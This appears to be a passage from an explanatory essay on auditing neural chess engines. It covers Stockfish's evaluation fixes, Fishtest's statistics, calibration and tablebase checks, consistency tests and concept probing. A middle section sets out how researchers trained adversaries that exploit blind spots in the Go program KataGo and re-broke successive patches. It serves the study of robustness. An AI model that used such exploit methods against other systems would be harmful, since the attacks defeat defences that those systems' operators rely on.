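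The small network never got the threat inputs that the main one received, and anematode removed it in May 2026. The removal lost a little Elo, and the argument in Next Chess Move for accepting that loss was partly about speed. Without the small network, the engine searched about 2.5% fewer positions per second on anematode's computer. A slowdown of that size should have lowered Elo by more than the tests showed, so the main network's better judgement probably made up for some of the loss.

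### Precision, side effects and knowledge

| Correction | Positions affected | Side effects | What developers had to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handcrafted evaluation for bishop endings, 2021 | A whole class of endings | Overruled the network in endings without the fault | That the ending is a draw, and that the old evaluation recognised it |
| Cornered bishop term, 2021 | One pattern | None measurable in ordinary chess | The pattern and how much it costs |
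| DFRC training data, 2022 | Potentially all | New weights throughout, and scores that needed rescaling | Which positions were missing from the data |
| Shrinking towards the fifty-move limit, 2021 | All, by one formula | Also shrinks real advantages | The rule, and that the engine was making no progress |
| Correction history, by 2024 | Groups that share pawns, pieces or recent moves | Limited to 32 units in the first version | Which features the errors go with |
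| Removal of the small network, 2026 | Lopsided positions | Slightly slower search and a small loss of Elo | That its judgement did harm in some of them |

More precise corrections required more chess knowledge. Vizvezdenec could fix the cornered bishop without disturbing anything else because the pattern already had a name, a definition and a value. Training on the DFRC data needed none of these and addressed faults that nobody had described, but it produced a new set of weights, so the developers had to check ordinary chess again. An engineer who can't say exactly what is wrong has to use a less precise method.

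Only retraining changed what the network had learned. The override and the grafted term left its mistakes in place but kept them from affecting play. That is enough for an engine as long as the workaround stays, but a developer who later deletes it can bring the fault back without touching the network.

All of these corrections began with a person noticing something. For correction history, someone noticed only that the evaluation's errors tend to recur in positions with the same pawn structure, and the engine could then find the particular errors by itself. In most of the other cases, somebody recognised a specific kind of position, sometimes by luck. For example, a developer called Shawn happened to spot the fortress that counted against the small network in one of the hundreds of thousands of games played in the longer test of its removal.

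## What do match results and consistency checks catch, and what do they miss?

Developers can still test an engine after switching to a network by using checks that don't require human-readable evaluation terms. They can run matches, compare the engine's scores with real game results, compare its moves with solved endgames, and check whether it scores equivalent positions alike.

### Fishtest's stopping rule

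A fixed-length match wastes games on changes that are obviously bad, so Fishtest uses a sequential test, which stops the match once the results are clear enough.

The tester first chooses two hypotheses about a change. H0 puts its value at e0 Elo and H1 puts it at e1 Elo, and each predicts how often the new version should win, draw and lose. After W wins, D draws and L losses, the log-likelihood ratio (LLR) measures which prediction fits better. In the form used by Debian's *SPRT.cpp*, a file of code for such tests, it is

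LLR = W × ln(w1/w0) + D × ln(d1/d0) + L × ln(l1/l0)

Here w1 is the probability of a win under H1, w0 is the probability of a win under H0, and the other letters are defined the same way. If the probability of a win is 26% under H1 and 25% under H0, each win adds ln(0.26/0.25), or 0.039, to the total, and each loss lowers it.

The test stops when the total reaches an upper or a lower bound. The bounds depend on two error rates: α, the chance of accepting H1 when H0 is true, and β, the chance of accepting H0 when H1 is true. Code in the forum thread *The SPRT without draw model* computes them as

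lower bound = ln(β/(1 − α)), upper bound = ln((1 − β)/α)

Fishtest sets both error rates to 0.05, according to another thread, *SPRT questions*. The upper bound is then ln(0.95/0.05) = ln 19 = 2.94, and the lower bound is −2.94. Any run of results that ends at the upper bound is at least 19 times as likely under H1 as under H0. The total probability of such runs is about 95% under H1, so the probability of wrongly reaching the upper bound under H0 is at most about 95%/19, or 5%.

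Fishtest applies this to pairs of games. The two versions play each opening twice with colours swapped, so an opening that strongly favours White tends to give each version one win. Stockfish's *Fishtest Mathematics* lists five outcomes for a pair, from two losses to two wins, and explains that counting pair outcomes saves a lot of testing. It also explains that Fishtest's hypotheses use normalised Elo, which divides a version's lead by the spread of the results. This way, the expected length of a test doesn't depend on how many draws the openings produce.

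For small differences, the ratio after N pairs is approximately

LLR = N × c² × (e1 − e0) × (e − (e0 + e1)/2), where c = √2/347.4 = 0.004071

and e is the lead measured so far, in normalised Elo. The ratio is positive whenever the measured lead is above the midpoint between the two hypotheses.

The simplification that peregrineshahin made in September 2022, to the rule for using the handcrafted evaluation, shows the test at work. A simplification only has to avoid doing much harm, so the hypotheses were a loss of 1.75 and a gain of 0.25. These were the results of the faster test:

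| Points from a pair of games | 0 | ½ | 1 | 1½ | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of pairs | 383 | 12,060 | 29,006 | 12,183 | 392 |

The simplified version averaged 0.50065 points per game, which works out at a normalised lead of 0.901. The midpoint of the hypotheses is −0.75, so

LLR = 54,024 × 0.004071² × 2 × (0.901 + 0.75) = 2.96

The test took 108,048 games, of which the new version won 28,904 and lost 28,763. Pairing the games reduced the variance to less than half of what it would have been if the same results had come from independent games. A second test, with more time per move, ended after 76,600 games at 2.93, which Fishtest recorded as a pass.

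### What a pass is worth

The results of the faster test were about 19 times as likely if the change gained 0.25 as if it lost 1.75, but a small loss is still possible. Fishtest's approximation, which treats the likelihood ratio as a random walk, gives the chance that a simplification passes for any true gain or loss.

| True value (normalised Elo) | Passes one test | Passes two tests |
|---|---|---|
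| +0.25 | 95% | 90% |
| 0 | 90% | 81% |
| −0.75 | 50% | 25% |
| −1.00 | 32% | 10% |
| −1.75 | 5% | 0.25% |

A simplification that weakens the engine by three quarters of a point therefore has a one in four chance of passing both tests, and several such losses could add up. Longer comparisons can reveal this gradual decline. For example, on the site that hosts peregrineshahin's commit message, each development version plays 20,000 games against Stockfish 15.

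The more changes developers test, the more worthless ones pass by luck. For Stockfish 15, developers tested nearly 13,000 changes and kept the best 200, according to the release notes. A worthless change has a 5% chance of passing a test whose null hypothesis is zero gain, and a 0.25% chance of passing two such tests. If all 13,000 changes had been worthless, about 32 would have passed both. So a few of the 200 may have passed by luck, but luck can't explain most of them, and the release was 36 Elo stronger than Stockfish 14.

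### Scores that match results

A match shows which of two versions is stronger, but not whether their scores correspond to real results. An evaluation is calibrated if positions with a given score are won as often as the score implies. Checking this takes only a large collection of games. The developers group positions by score and by the material left on the board, then count the wins, draws and losses in each group.

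Stockfish 15.1 introduced a scale based on such counts, on which +1.00 means a 50% chance of winning. According to the release notes, the new convention made scores somewhat lower than before and would keep them consistent in future versions. Without it, the meaning of a score could change with every new network.

Calibration is still an average, so errors in opposite directions can cancel. Suppose a score of +1.00 means a 50% chance of winning, and 1,000 positions have that score. The side ahead wins 54% of 900 ordinary positions and 14% of 100 blocked ones, which makes 486 + 14 = 500 wins. The score is perfectly calibrated overall, but it greatly overstates the chance of winning a blocked position. To find this error, somebody has to think of counting blocked positions separately.

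### Endgames with known answers

For positions with very few pieces, endgame tablebases list the result of perfect play, so nobody has to rely on averages. Programs build them by starting from checkmates and working backwards. Bojun Guo and Ronald de Man made the first free set covering seven pieces, as revoof announced on Lichess in *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*. The wrong rook pawn ending that Stockfish misjudged in 2021 can have as few as four pieces, so the tables contain the right answer.

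Sadmine, Husna and Müller (2023), in *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, checked the moves of Stockfish 15.1 and Leela against the tables in 17 types of ending with three to five pieces. They counted a move as a mistake if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. Without search, Stockfish made mistakes in 1.47% of winning positions and 1.67% of drawn ones, compared with 1.32% and 1.07% for Leela. In drawn positions with a queen against a rook, Stockfish's error rate reached 9.6%.

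The tables also help describe the errors. With a queen and rook against a single pawn, Stockfish made mistakes in only 0.26% of the winning positions. A human player would usually take a pawn that is under attack, but the pawn was under attack in 87% of the positions Stockfish got wrong, compared with 57.5% of those it got right.

These figures need some caution. Sadmine and colleagues say the moves made without search came from Stockfish's policy network, a network that proposes moves, but Stockfish doesn't have one. They also set Stockfish's rating to 2850, the highest its handicap setting allowed. If this switched the handicap on, some of Stockfish's errors were deliberate. Both engines made far fewer mistakes in a follow-up that let them search up to 400 positions per move on four difficult sets of positions.

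The remaining errors have little effect on game results. Stockfish's developers measured how much the engine gained in fast games from consulting endgame tables with up to six pieces. The gain was 15.8 Elo for Stockfish 11, the last release without a network, between 7 and 11 for the next three releases, and 2.7 ± 1.4 for Stockfish 15. Judged by game results alone, the tables would seem nearly worthless to the engine, but they are an auditor's only source in chess that gives the correct result for every position it covers. They stop at seven pieces, and nothing equivalent exists for human values.

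### Comparing equivalent positions

For positions outside the tables, an auditor usually can't prove that a score is wrong, but can sometimes prove that two scores are inconsistent. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) explains that the tester changes an input in a way that should have a known effect on the output, then checks for that effect. For example, swapping the colours of all the pieces should turn White's advantage into an equal advantage for Black.

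Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, applied four such checks to Leela and Stockfish.

- Forced moves: if a player has only one legal move, playing it shouldn't change the evaluation.
- Recommended moves: the evaluation should stay about the same after the engine's own best move.
- Mirroring: if the players exchange positions, the evaluation should stay the same for the player to move.
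- Board transformations: without pawns or castling, rotating or reflecting the board changes nothing that matters.

They used middlegame positions from master games for the first three checks and randomly generated boards with eight pieces and no pawns for the last. They put all scores on a scale from −1 (loss) to +1 (win), with 0 for a draw, and recorded the difference between the scores for equivalent positions.

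They tested Stockfish 15.1 with each of its two evaluations. To make the comparison fair, they adjusted the amount of search until each version was about as strong as Leela searching 400 positions, or nodes. This took about 81,000 nodes with the network and about 4.1 million with the handcrafted evaluation. The table shows the share of cases where the scores differed by more than 0.05, with the share where they differed by more than 0.5 in brackets.

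| Check | Leela, 400 nodes | Stockfish network, 81,000 nodes | Stockfish handcrafted, 4.1 million nodes | Stockfish handcrafted, 81,000 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended moves | 19.5% (0.03%) | 25.6% (1.1%) | 17.0% (0.2%) | 23.2% (1.2%) |
| Mirroring | 0.4% (<0.01%) | 25.0% (0.9%) | 16.4% (0.2%) | 25.8% (1.0%) |
| Forced moves | 6.3% (0.01%) | 11.1% (0.8%) | 15.6% (0.4%) | 25.0% (1.9%) |
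| Board transformations | 20.2% (0.09%) | 7.5% (1.8%) | 3.7% (0.4%) | 25.9% (6.9%) |

At equal strength, the handcrafted version was more consistent on nearly every measure, but it searched about fifty times as many positions. When both versions searched 81,000 nodes, the handcrafted one did about as well as the learned one on recommended moves and mirroring, and much worse on the other two checks. Fluri and colleagues took this as slight evidence that the amount of search matters more for consistency than the evaluation does. In these results, an evaluation with readable terms didn't make the engine's judgement more consistent.

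The mirroring results also suggest that search causes many of the failures. Both of Stockfish's evaluations treat the two colours alike by design, so exchanging the players' positions should barely affect them. The search, however, may try moves in a different order and reach its node limit at a different point. An auditor who blamed the network for every mirroring failure would probably be mistaken. Board transformations test the evaluation more directly. With equal search, the network failed those tests much less often than the handcrafted evaluation, possibly because the handcrafted terms still rewarded pieces for standing on particular ranks when no pawns were left to make the direction of the board matter.

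Leela's figures aren't directly comparable with Stockfish's, because Stockfish's converted scores reach −1 and +1 more easily. Leela's large failures were rare, but in one position from a master game, it gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, its estimate fell to zero because White could then force a win by attacking the king.

Increasing Leela's search eightfold, from 400 to 3,200 nodes, cut its failures on the recommended-move check by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. Looking for failures deliberately found them at a higher rate than random sampling. At 1,600 nodes, 0.05% of random boards produced a difference above 0.5. Fluri and colleagues then used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly selects the boards with the largest differences and varies them by moving or exchanging pieces. In three runs, it raised that share to between 0.2% and 0.5%.

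Researchers disagree about how much such checks reveal about Stockfish. Martin, Khelladi and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines*, repeated earlier tests of this kind and concluded that the method isn't yet effective at finding faults in Stockfish. They warned that changing the settings or positions can drastically alter the results, and that testers must verify their rules against the details of chess. *Beyond Accuracy* reports that Stockfish was much more consistent with deeper searches and positions from real games. A violation proves that at least one score is wrong, but after a short search this may be only the ordinary error of an incomplete calculation.

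Passing the checks proves even less. An evaluation that scored every position as equal would pass all four, and so would one that undervalued a cornered bishop by the same amount on both sides of the board.

### Faults that ordinary games rarely reach

Match results can also miss small faults. Suppose a fault turns a win into a draw in one game out of every thousand. Fixing it would raise the average score by 0.0005, or about 0.35 Elo. Even after 108,048 games, the September 2022 test had a standard error of about 0.5 Elo. A fault of that size could spoil the evaluation of every position of a certain type without being detectable in the match result.

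Most tests don't give such a fault a chance to affect the result. Stockfish usually plays against an almost identical copy of itself, so both sides share the same blind spots and neither plays to exploit them. The choice of starting positions hides other faults, as it did with the cornered bishop when Fishtest did not support Chess960.

### Opponents trained to find the fault

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) shows how large such a gap can be in Go, a game in which players place stones on a grid, capture stones by surrounding them, and compete for territory. The paper describes an attack on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. Like AlphaZero, KataGo combines a search with a network trained on games the program played against itself.

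The attackers trained a second program, the adversary, against fixed copies of KataGo, starting with early, weak versions and moving to stronger ones as the adversary began to win. The adversary learned only from its own moves, and its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The attackers could run that network on any position but didn't look at its weights.

The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. This worked in 99.9% of games when KataGo didn't search. The researchers then added a rule against such passes, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games of the next test. They trained a second adversary against the patched program, and this one got KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then captured it. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move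 before the capture.

More search helped KataGo only a little. The table shows the adversary's results against the unpatched program. A visit is one step of KataGo's search. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than any human at 4,096 visits per move.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
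| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The adversary beats KataGo but is a poor Go player that loses to amateurs. KataGo beats professionals, who would easily beat the adversary. No set of Elo ratings can represent this cycle, because the ratings depend on strength against one opponent predicting strength against the others. People could also learn the attack. One of the researchers, a Go expert, used it without computer help to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot, and also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start.

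KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with such rings. The original adversary soon stopped winning. But after more training against the new networks, the adversary won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits with a slightly different version of the same trick.

Two years after the first attack, Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). The first was KataGo's own, which by then included many more positions. The second was nine rounds in which an adversary looked for attacks and the defender trained against them. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its picture of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The researchers then trained new adversaries against each defence.

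| Defence | Defender's visits per move | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo's extra training, December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo's extra training, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo's extra training, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer network | 65,536 | 78% |

The attack with the 91% win rate used a new trick that got KataGo to give away two stones for no good reason. The other attacks in the table all used rings. The adversary that won 81% of its games used less than 5% of the computation that went into training its opponent, although it won only 4% when the defender had 4,096 visits. The defences did make attacks harder. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the same research, reports that the win rate of the 65% adversary dropped to 27% at 65,536 visits.

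Tseng and colleagues suspect that the weakness to large rings of stones comes from training, because a transformer has it too. A program that only plays itself may never face an opponent who builds rings on purpose. KataGo's developer had suggested that convolutional networks learn a local rule for whether a group of stones is safe, and that this rule fails on large rings. That explanation is plausible, but the transformer result counts against it.

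A network that mixes convolutional and transformer layers has done better against the old attack. In *ResTNet*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024) alternated the two types of layer, and the existing adversary's success rate fell from 70.44% to 23.91% in 720 games from positions with rings. However, they didn't train a new adversary against their network. KataGo's extra training had also looked successful until somebody trained a new adversary against it.

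Wang and colleagues attacked a Go program, KataGo, rather than a chess engine, and they acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. To find the source of the error, they compared the activity inside KataGo's network on two positions that differed by a single stone, so that the ring was complete in one and open in the other. At layer 26, a few channels, or groups of internal values, differed sharply between the two positions, and training against the attack changed the same channels. But the researchers knew which positions to compare only because the adversary had already found the fault.

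## Do the old handcrafted terms explain the network's verdicts?

Unlike the researchers who examined KataGo, a chess auditor has a list of the named terms that the network replaced. Anyone with an older version of Stockfish can still compute the thirteen handcrafted terms for a position and compare them with the network's score. Researchers have used these terms in two ways. Some fit a surrogate model, a simple formula that approximates the network's score using only the terms. Others train a probe to estimate the value of a term from the numbers inside the network.

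According to the published figures, the handcrafted terms account for between just under half and three quarters of the variation in the network's scores. Material alone accounts for more than half of the larger figure. The old king safety term contributes very little, although the network seems to assess attacks on the king better than the handcrafted evaluation did.

### Imitating the score

A linear surrogate is a weighted sum of the terms:

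ŷ = w0 + w1c1 + w2c2 + … + w13c13

Here c1 to c13 are the values of the terms in a position, and ŷ is the surrogate's guess at the network's score, y. The fitting procedure chooses the weights that make the squared errors as small as possible over a large set of positions. R² then measures how good the imitation is:

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

where ȳ is the network's average score. An R² of 1 means that the surrogate reproduces every score. An R² of 0 means that it does no better than giving every position the average.

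Take four made-up positions and two terms, with all values in pawns.

| Position | Material | King safety | Network | Surrogate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | +1 | +2.0 | +1.5 | +0.5 |
| B | +1 | −1 | 0.0 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| C | −1 | +1 | −1.0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| D | −1 | −1 | −1.0 | −1.5 | +0.5 |

The best-fitting weights are 1 for material and 0.5 for king safety. The squared errors add up to 1 and the network's squared scores add up to 6, so R² is 1 − 1/6, or about 0.83. The handcrafted evaluation counts both terms at full value, so this network gives king safety half its old weight. The remaining errors come from something a weighted sum of these two terms can't express.

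Shapley values divide R² among the terms. Suppose material alone gives an R² of 0.60, king safety alone gives 0.30, and the two together give only 0.70 because they partly overlap. Material adds 0.60 if it enters the formula first and 0.40 if it enters after king safety, so its share is the average, 0.50. King safety adds 0.30 if it enters first and 0.10 if it enters second, so its share is 0.20. The shares always add up to the R² of the full surrogate. Thirteen terms have more than six billion possible orders, so in practice researchers average over a random sample of them.

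A surrogate can have a high R² and still fail on close positions, because R² depends mostly on positions with large scores. Suppose half the positions in a sample are decided, at +10 or −10, and the other half are close, at +0.5 or −0.5. A surrogate that predicts the decided positions exactly and scores every close one as 0 has an R² of 0.998, yet it can't show which side is better in the close positions, where a player would most want an explanation.

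### Thirteen terms against Stockfish 14.1

In *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent* (August 2023), Pálsson and Björnsson fitted such surrogates to Stockfish 14.1, a 2021 release that included both evaluations. They took 100,000 random positions from a data set generated by Leela and computed the thirteen terms, the handcrafted score and the network's score for each, all without search.

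The first surrogate used only the number of pieces of each kind that the players had. The piece values it gave for both evaluations were close to the textbook values, which Shannon had also used. They were slightly higher than the textbook values for the handcrafted evaluation, especially for the queen, and slightly lower for the network. In both, pawns gained value relative to the other pieces as the game went on.

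The surrogate with all thirteen terms produced these Shapley shares of R². The bottom row is the sum of each column.

| Term | Network | Handcrafted evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Material | 0.412 | 0.573 |
| Winnable | 0.187 | 0.147 |
| Passed pawns | 0.055 | 0.045 |
| Imbalance | 0.040 | 0.076 |
| Mobility | 0.023 | 0.035 |
| King safety | 0.019 | 0.086 |
| Threats | 0.004 | 0.012 |
| Rooks | 0.003 | 0.009 |
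| Bishops | 0.002 | 0.003 |
| Space | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Pawns | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Knights | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Queens | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| Total | 0.749 | 1.000 |

The handcrafted column adds up to 1 because the handcrafted evaluation is the sum of these terms. The network's column adds up to 0.749, which implies that the terms account for about 75% of the variation in its scores. But the paper's text says they explain less than 50%, and calls this a relatively low fidelity.

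The two figures can't both describe the same fit to the same positions. The lower one may come from a different version of the surrogate, since Pálsson and Björnsson also tried a fit that minimises absolute errors instead of squared ones, or one of the figures may be a mistake. The paper doesn't explain the difference. Pálsson's doctoral thesis, *Explaining Intelligent Game-Playing Agents* (2024), states that the code is public, so someone could rerun the regression to find out.

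The choice between them affects how closely the terms can approximate the network's scores, but neither figure would satisfy an auditor. At an R² of 0.75, the surrogate's typical error is half the typical spread of the network's scores, and at 0.50 it is about 70% of the spread.

A term can also have a high share but a low weight if it overlaps with other terms. Winnable has the second-largest share for the network, larger than its share for the handcrafted evaluation. But when Pálsson and Björnsson compared the surrogate's weights, it was one of three terms, with space and king safety, that counted for much less in the network. Winnable probably overlaps with the other terms, because Stockfish's code calculates it from their running total. Its share may therefore reflect who is ahead more than how hard the advantage is to convert.

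Another surrogate used simpler yes-or-no features along with the piece counts. Other things being equal, the network scored a side higher if it had two bishops, connected rooks or control of an open file, or if its opponent had doubled pawns, all of which a club player would also count as advantages.

### The king safety result

King safety accounts for 8.6% of the variation in the handcrafted score and 1.9% in the network's. Someone who saw only these numbers might worry that the network neglects the king.

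Pálsson and Björnsson manually examined positions in which the two evaluations clearly favoured different sides. The network seemed better at recognising threats that take several moves to carry out, such as forks, mating attacks and pawns about to promote. The handcrafted evaluation often exaggerated the danger when a rook or queen could attack the king immediately. This fits the king danger formula, which gives large values to safe checks and squares the total.

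They concluded that the network understands king safety but evaluates it in a different and more effective way. This is plausible, because an engine that neglected its king is unlikely to have beaten the handcrafted version so heavily. The squaring could also explain part of the drop. It produced occasional very large penalties, which R² weights heavily, so a network that gives milder scores in those positions would lower the term's share. But the evidence that the network evaluates king safety better is a set of positions inspected by hand, with examples but no count of how often each evaluation was right.

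The surrogate alone can't distinguish a network that ignores the king from one that evaluates the king by different criteria, because the old term would get a low share in both cases. Pálsson and Björnsson had to look at actual positions to tell them apart. They found cases that the network handles well, but not the rule that replaced the old term.

### Reading a term from inside the network

A surrogate treats the network as a sealed box, whereas a probe uses the internal numbers that the network computes on the way to its score. In its simplest form it is also a weighted sum:

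g(z) = w · z + b

Here z is the list of internal numbers at one layer of the network, and training chooses w and b so that g(z) is as close as possible to c, the value of a term. Researchers usually add a penalty for large weights to keep the probe from fitting chance patterns in the data. They test the probe on new positions and report R². For a yes-or-no concept, the probe outputs a probability, and the score can be twice the accuracy minus one, so that 90% accuracy scores 0.8 and guessing scores 0.

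Suppose a layer consists of two numbers, which are 10 and 4 in a position where mobility is 6, and 3 and 5 in one where mobility is −2. If subtracting the second number from the first also gives the right mobility in every other position, the probe has an R² of 1. Suppose instead that each number is either 0 or 1, with all four combinations equally common, and that a term is 1 when the two numbers differ and 0 otherwise. The layer determines the term, but the probe's best prediction is ½ for every position, so R² is 0. A low score can therefore mean that the information is missing or that it is stored in a form that a weighted sum can't recover.

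Pálsson and Björnsson probed Stockfish 14.1 at its inputs and after its first layer. Every term was easier to read after the first layer, so the trained layer did more than pass its inputs along. Probe accuracy more than quadrupled for the winnable term but hardly changed for space. They also probed each of the network's eight stages separately. Material was easy to read at every stage. Winnable and passed pawns became easier to read as pieces left the board. King safety and threats were hard to read at most stages, but less so early in the game and near the end.

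### A network that never learned from the terms

Some of the overlap in Stockfish 14.1 could be inherited, because the first Stockfish networks learned from handcrafted scores. AlphaZero is a cleaner test because it learned only from its own games.

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, trained an AlphaZero network for a million steps and probed it for chess concepts after each of its 20 blocks of layers, at many points during training. Each probe learned from up to 100,000 positions from human games and was tested on 30,000 others. The concepts included the handcrafted evaluation terms of Stockfish 8 and 116 simpler ones that the researchers wrote, such as whether a player can capture the enemy queen. They chose this version of Stockfish so that they could draw on existing commentary about how AlphaZero's play differed from Stockfish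 8's.

They compared each probe with one trained on the raw input and one trained on an untrained network. For many concepts, both of these did poorly and the probe on the trained network did well. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), an earlier, longer version of the paper, gives more detail on this table.

| Concept | What the probes found |
|---|---|
| Stockfish 8's total score | Hard to read before 16,000 steps; R² above 0.75 after ten blocks from 64,000 steps on |
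| Material | Readable in early blocks, but less so in later blocks after 100,000 steps |
| Imbalance | Readable in early blocks, but not from the last one |
| Threats | Fairly low accuracy, peaking in an early block and then falling |
| Opponent threatens mate in one | Accuracy rises through the whole network |
| Own pawns on the colour of one's bishop | Low accuracy everywhere |

Many concepts became readable at around 32,000 training steps, and most of the improvement came in the network's first ten blocks. A second training run gave similar results. So a network can develop something close to Stockfish's old judgement without having seen it. The 0.75 for the total score measures how well AlphaZero's internal numbers predict the handcrafted score, whereas the 0.749 for Stockfish 14.1 measures how well the handcrafted terms predict the network's score.

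Threats are an exception. The probes detected specific threats accurately, such as a possible queen capture, but were less accurate on Stockfish's overall threats term. That term combines a list of threats with a value assigned to each, and AlphaZero may recognise the same threats but value them differently. As AlphaZero got stronger, its internal activity matched the term better at first and then less well.

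In all twelve positions where the probe for the total score erred most in White's favour, White could capture Black's queen. McGrath and colleagues suggest that this comes from a difference in how the two engines search. Stockfish's search plays out captures before it applies the evaluation, so the evaluation did not need to account for a queen about to be captured. AlphaZero's search can stop halfway through an exchange, so its network has to account for the next move. The handcrafted terms were designed for one kind of search, and a network used with another kind may need concepts that those terms leave out.

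### From concepts to AlphaZero's verdict

Finding a concept inside a network doesn't show that it affects the score. McGrath and colleagues therefore also fitted a surrogate to AlphaZero's prediction of the game's result:

v̂ = tanh(w · c + b)

The function tanh keeps v̂ between −1 and +1, the same range as the prediction. With piece counts as the only inputs, the fitted values approached the textbook ones after 128,000 training steps. With six Stockfish 8 terms as inputs, material mattered from early on, while king safety, threats and mobility gained substantial weight only after about 32,000 steps. Imbalance ended up with almost no weight, which is consistent with the failure to read it from the last block. Space gains weight late in training in the 2021 version of the paper, but is among the earliest terms to gain weight in the 2022 version.

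These weights show which of the six terms mattered most in the surrogate, but the main text doesn't report the surrogate's R². So we have no AlphaZero figure to compare with the disputed 50% or 75% for Stockfish, and we can't tell how well the six terms predict the network's verdict.

Before seeing the other results, Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the paper's authors, studied games between versions of AlphaZero from different points in training. In his view, the version at 32,000 steps handled material well but underestimated its opponent's attacks, and the main improvement by 64,000 steps was in king safety. The surrogate's weight for king safety was growing at roughly the same time. One expert's impressions don't prove a connection, but they make it less likely that the weights are an artefact of the method.

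McGrath and colleagues warn that their methods "only represent correlation and not causation". A probe for king safety may be detecting some other quantity that usually correlates with it. The normal way to rule this out is to change only the concept being tested, which is often impossible in chess. If a queen under attack is pinned to its own king, moving it out of danger would expose the king to check, which changes a second concept. Researchers could alter the network's internal numbers instead, but this might put the network into a state that no real position produces.

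### Bishops, knights and dead cells

*Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents* (Pálsson and Björnsson, 2024) describes a way to measure how much a concept matters to a network. Pálsson and Björnsson trained new networks for Stockfish 15.1, each on data that left out every position containing a certain concept. Each network then played 9,000 games against one trained on all the data.

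| Positions left out of training | Elo lost |
|---|---|
| Only one side has a queen | 31.6 ± 3.8 |
| Only one side has a pair of bishops | 21.7 ± 3.6 |
| Only one side has a pair of rooks | 11.7 ± 3.4 |
| Only one side has a pair of knights | 10.0 ± 3.8 |
| Each side has one bishop, on opposite colours | 6.7 ± 3.3 |
| Five pawns stand on dark squares | 1.8 ± 3.3 |

The last concept was a control, designed to be useless. Probes could read the bishop pair and the knight pair from the normal network almost equally well, yet the bishop pair added about twice as much Elo. Someone who relied only on the probes would have rated the two as equally important, contrary to the game results and to chess books.

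Across the six concepts, a linear probe's accuracy correlated with the Elo loss at 0.69. With so few concepts, unrelated numbers would produce a correlation that strong about one time in eight. The drop in a probe's accuracy when the network had never trained on the concept was a better guide. With a small neural network as the probe, this drop correlated with the Elo loss at 0.92. But measuring this drop requires training a new network for every concept, and leaving positions out of training may also remove other useful knowledge.

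Pálsson and Björnsson also showed that linear probes can miss information that is present. They trained a network to compress a chess position into 32 numbers and rebuild it, which it eventually did almost perfectly. As training went on, a linear probe got worse at telling from the 32 numbers whether White had a queen. The rebuilt positions had the queen in the right place, so the 32 numbers must have contained that information. A neural network probe was much better at detecting it. This is a reason for caution about the low scores for king safety and threats in Stockfish 14.1, which came from linear probes.

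*Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (Lovering, Forde and colleagues, 2022) tested more directly whether a program uses a concept. The study examined an AlphaZero-style program that plays Hex on a 9 × 9 board of hexagons. Two players take turns filling cells, and each tries to connect two opposite edges. The researchers trained probes for nine patterns that human players learn, and set up positions in which the program had to use a pattern correctly to win. One pattern is the bridge, in which two pieces have two empty cells between them. If the opponent fills one, the player connects through the other.

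By the end of training, the program both represented the helpful patterns and used them to win. It did worse with dead cells, which can't affect the result whoever fills them. The probes detected these less well, and the program still wasted moves on them in about a quarter of the tests. Lovering and colleagues suggest that it keeps making these moves because they don't change who wins. Someone who expected such a strong program to share the human rule against wasted moves would be wrong.

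For most patterns in the Hex study, Lovering and colleagues found that the program both represented the pattern and used it in play. They had added the playing tests because a network might represent a concept without using it, and the study is sometimes cited to show that networks can do this. The program began to pass the playing tests before the probes improved, apparently because its search found the patterns first and the network learned them later. The study didn't test whether an error in representing a pattern causes an error in play.

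### Probes on shuffled positions

All these probes were tested on positions similar to the ones they learned from. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025), Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues checked what happens in Chess960. They studied a 270-million-parameter transformer that plays ordinary chess at grandmaster level without search but is much weaker at Chess960.

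The researchers used six strategic themes as their concepts, including knight outposts, open files and control of the centre. They took labelled positions for ordinary chess from an existing collection, and strong players selected and labelled 240 new positions for Chess960, 40 for each theme. The researchers trained three kinds of probe on ordinary chess and tested them on both sets.

| Theme (logistic regression probe) | Ordinary chess | Chess960 |
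|---|---|---|
| Knight outposts | 79.6% | 67.9% |
| Open files and diagonals | 72.9% | 63.3% |
| Pawn play in the centre | 81.8% | 72.6% |
| Advancing the f-, g- and h-pawns | 77.2% | 70.4% |
| Advancing the a-, b- and c-pawns | 77.0% | 72.5% |
| Control of the centre | 70.6% | 69.2% |

The paper's text gives a drop of 10–20%, but the drops in its results range from 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points across all three kinds of probe and average 7.6.

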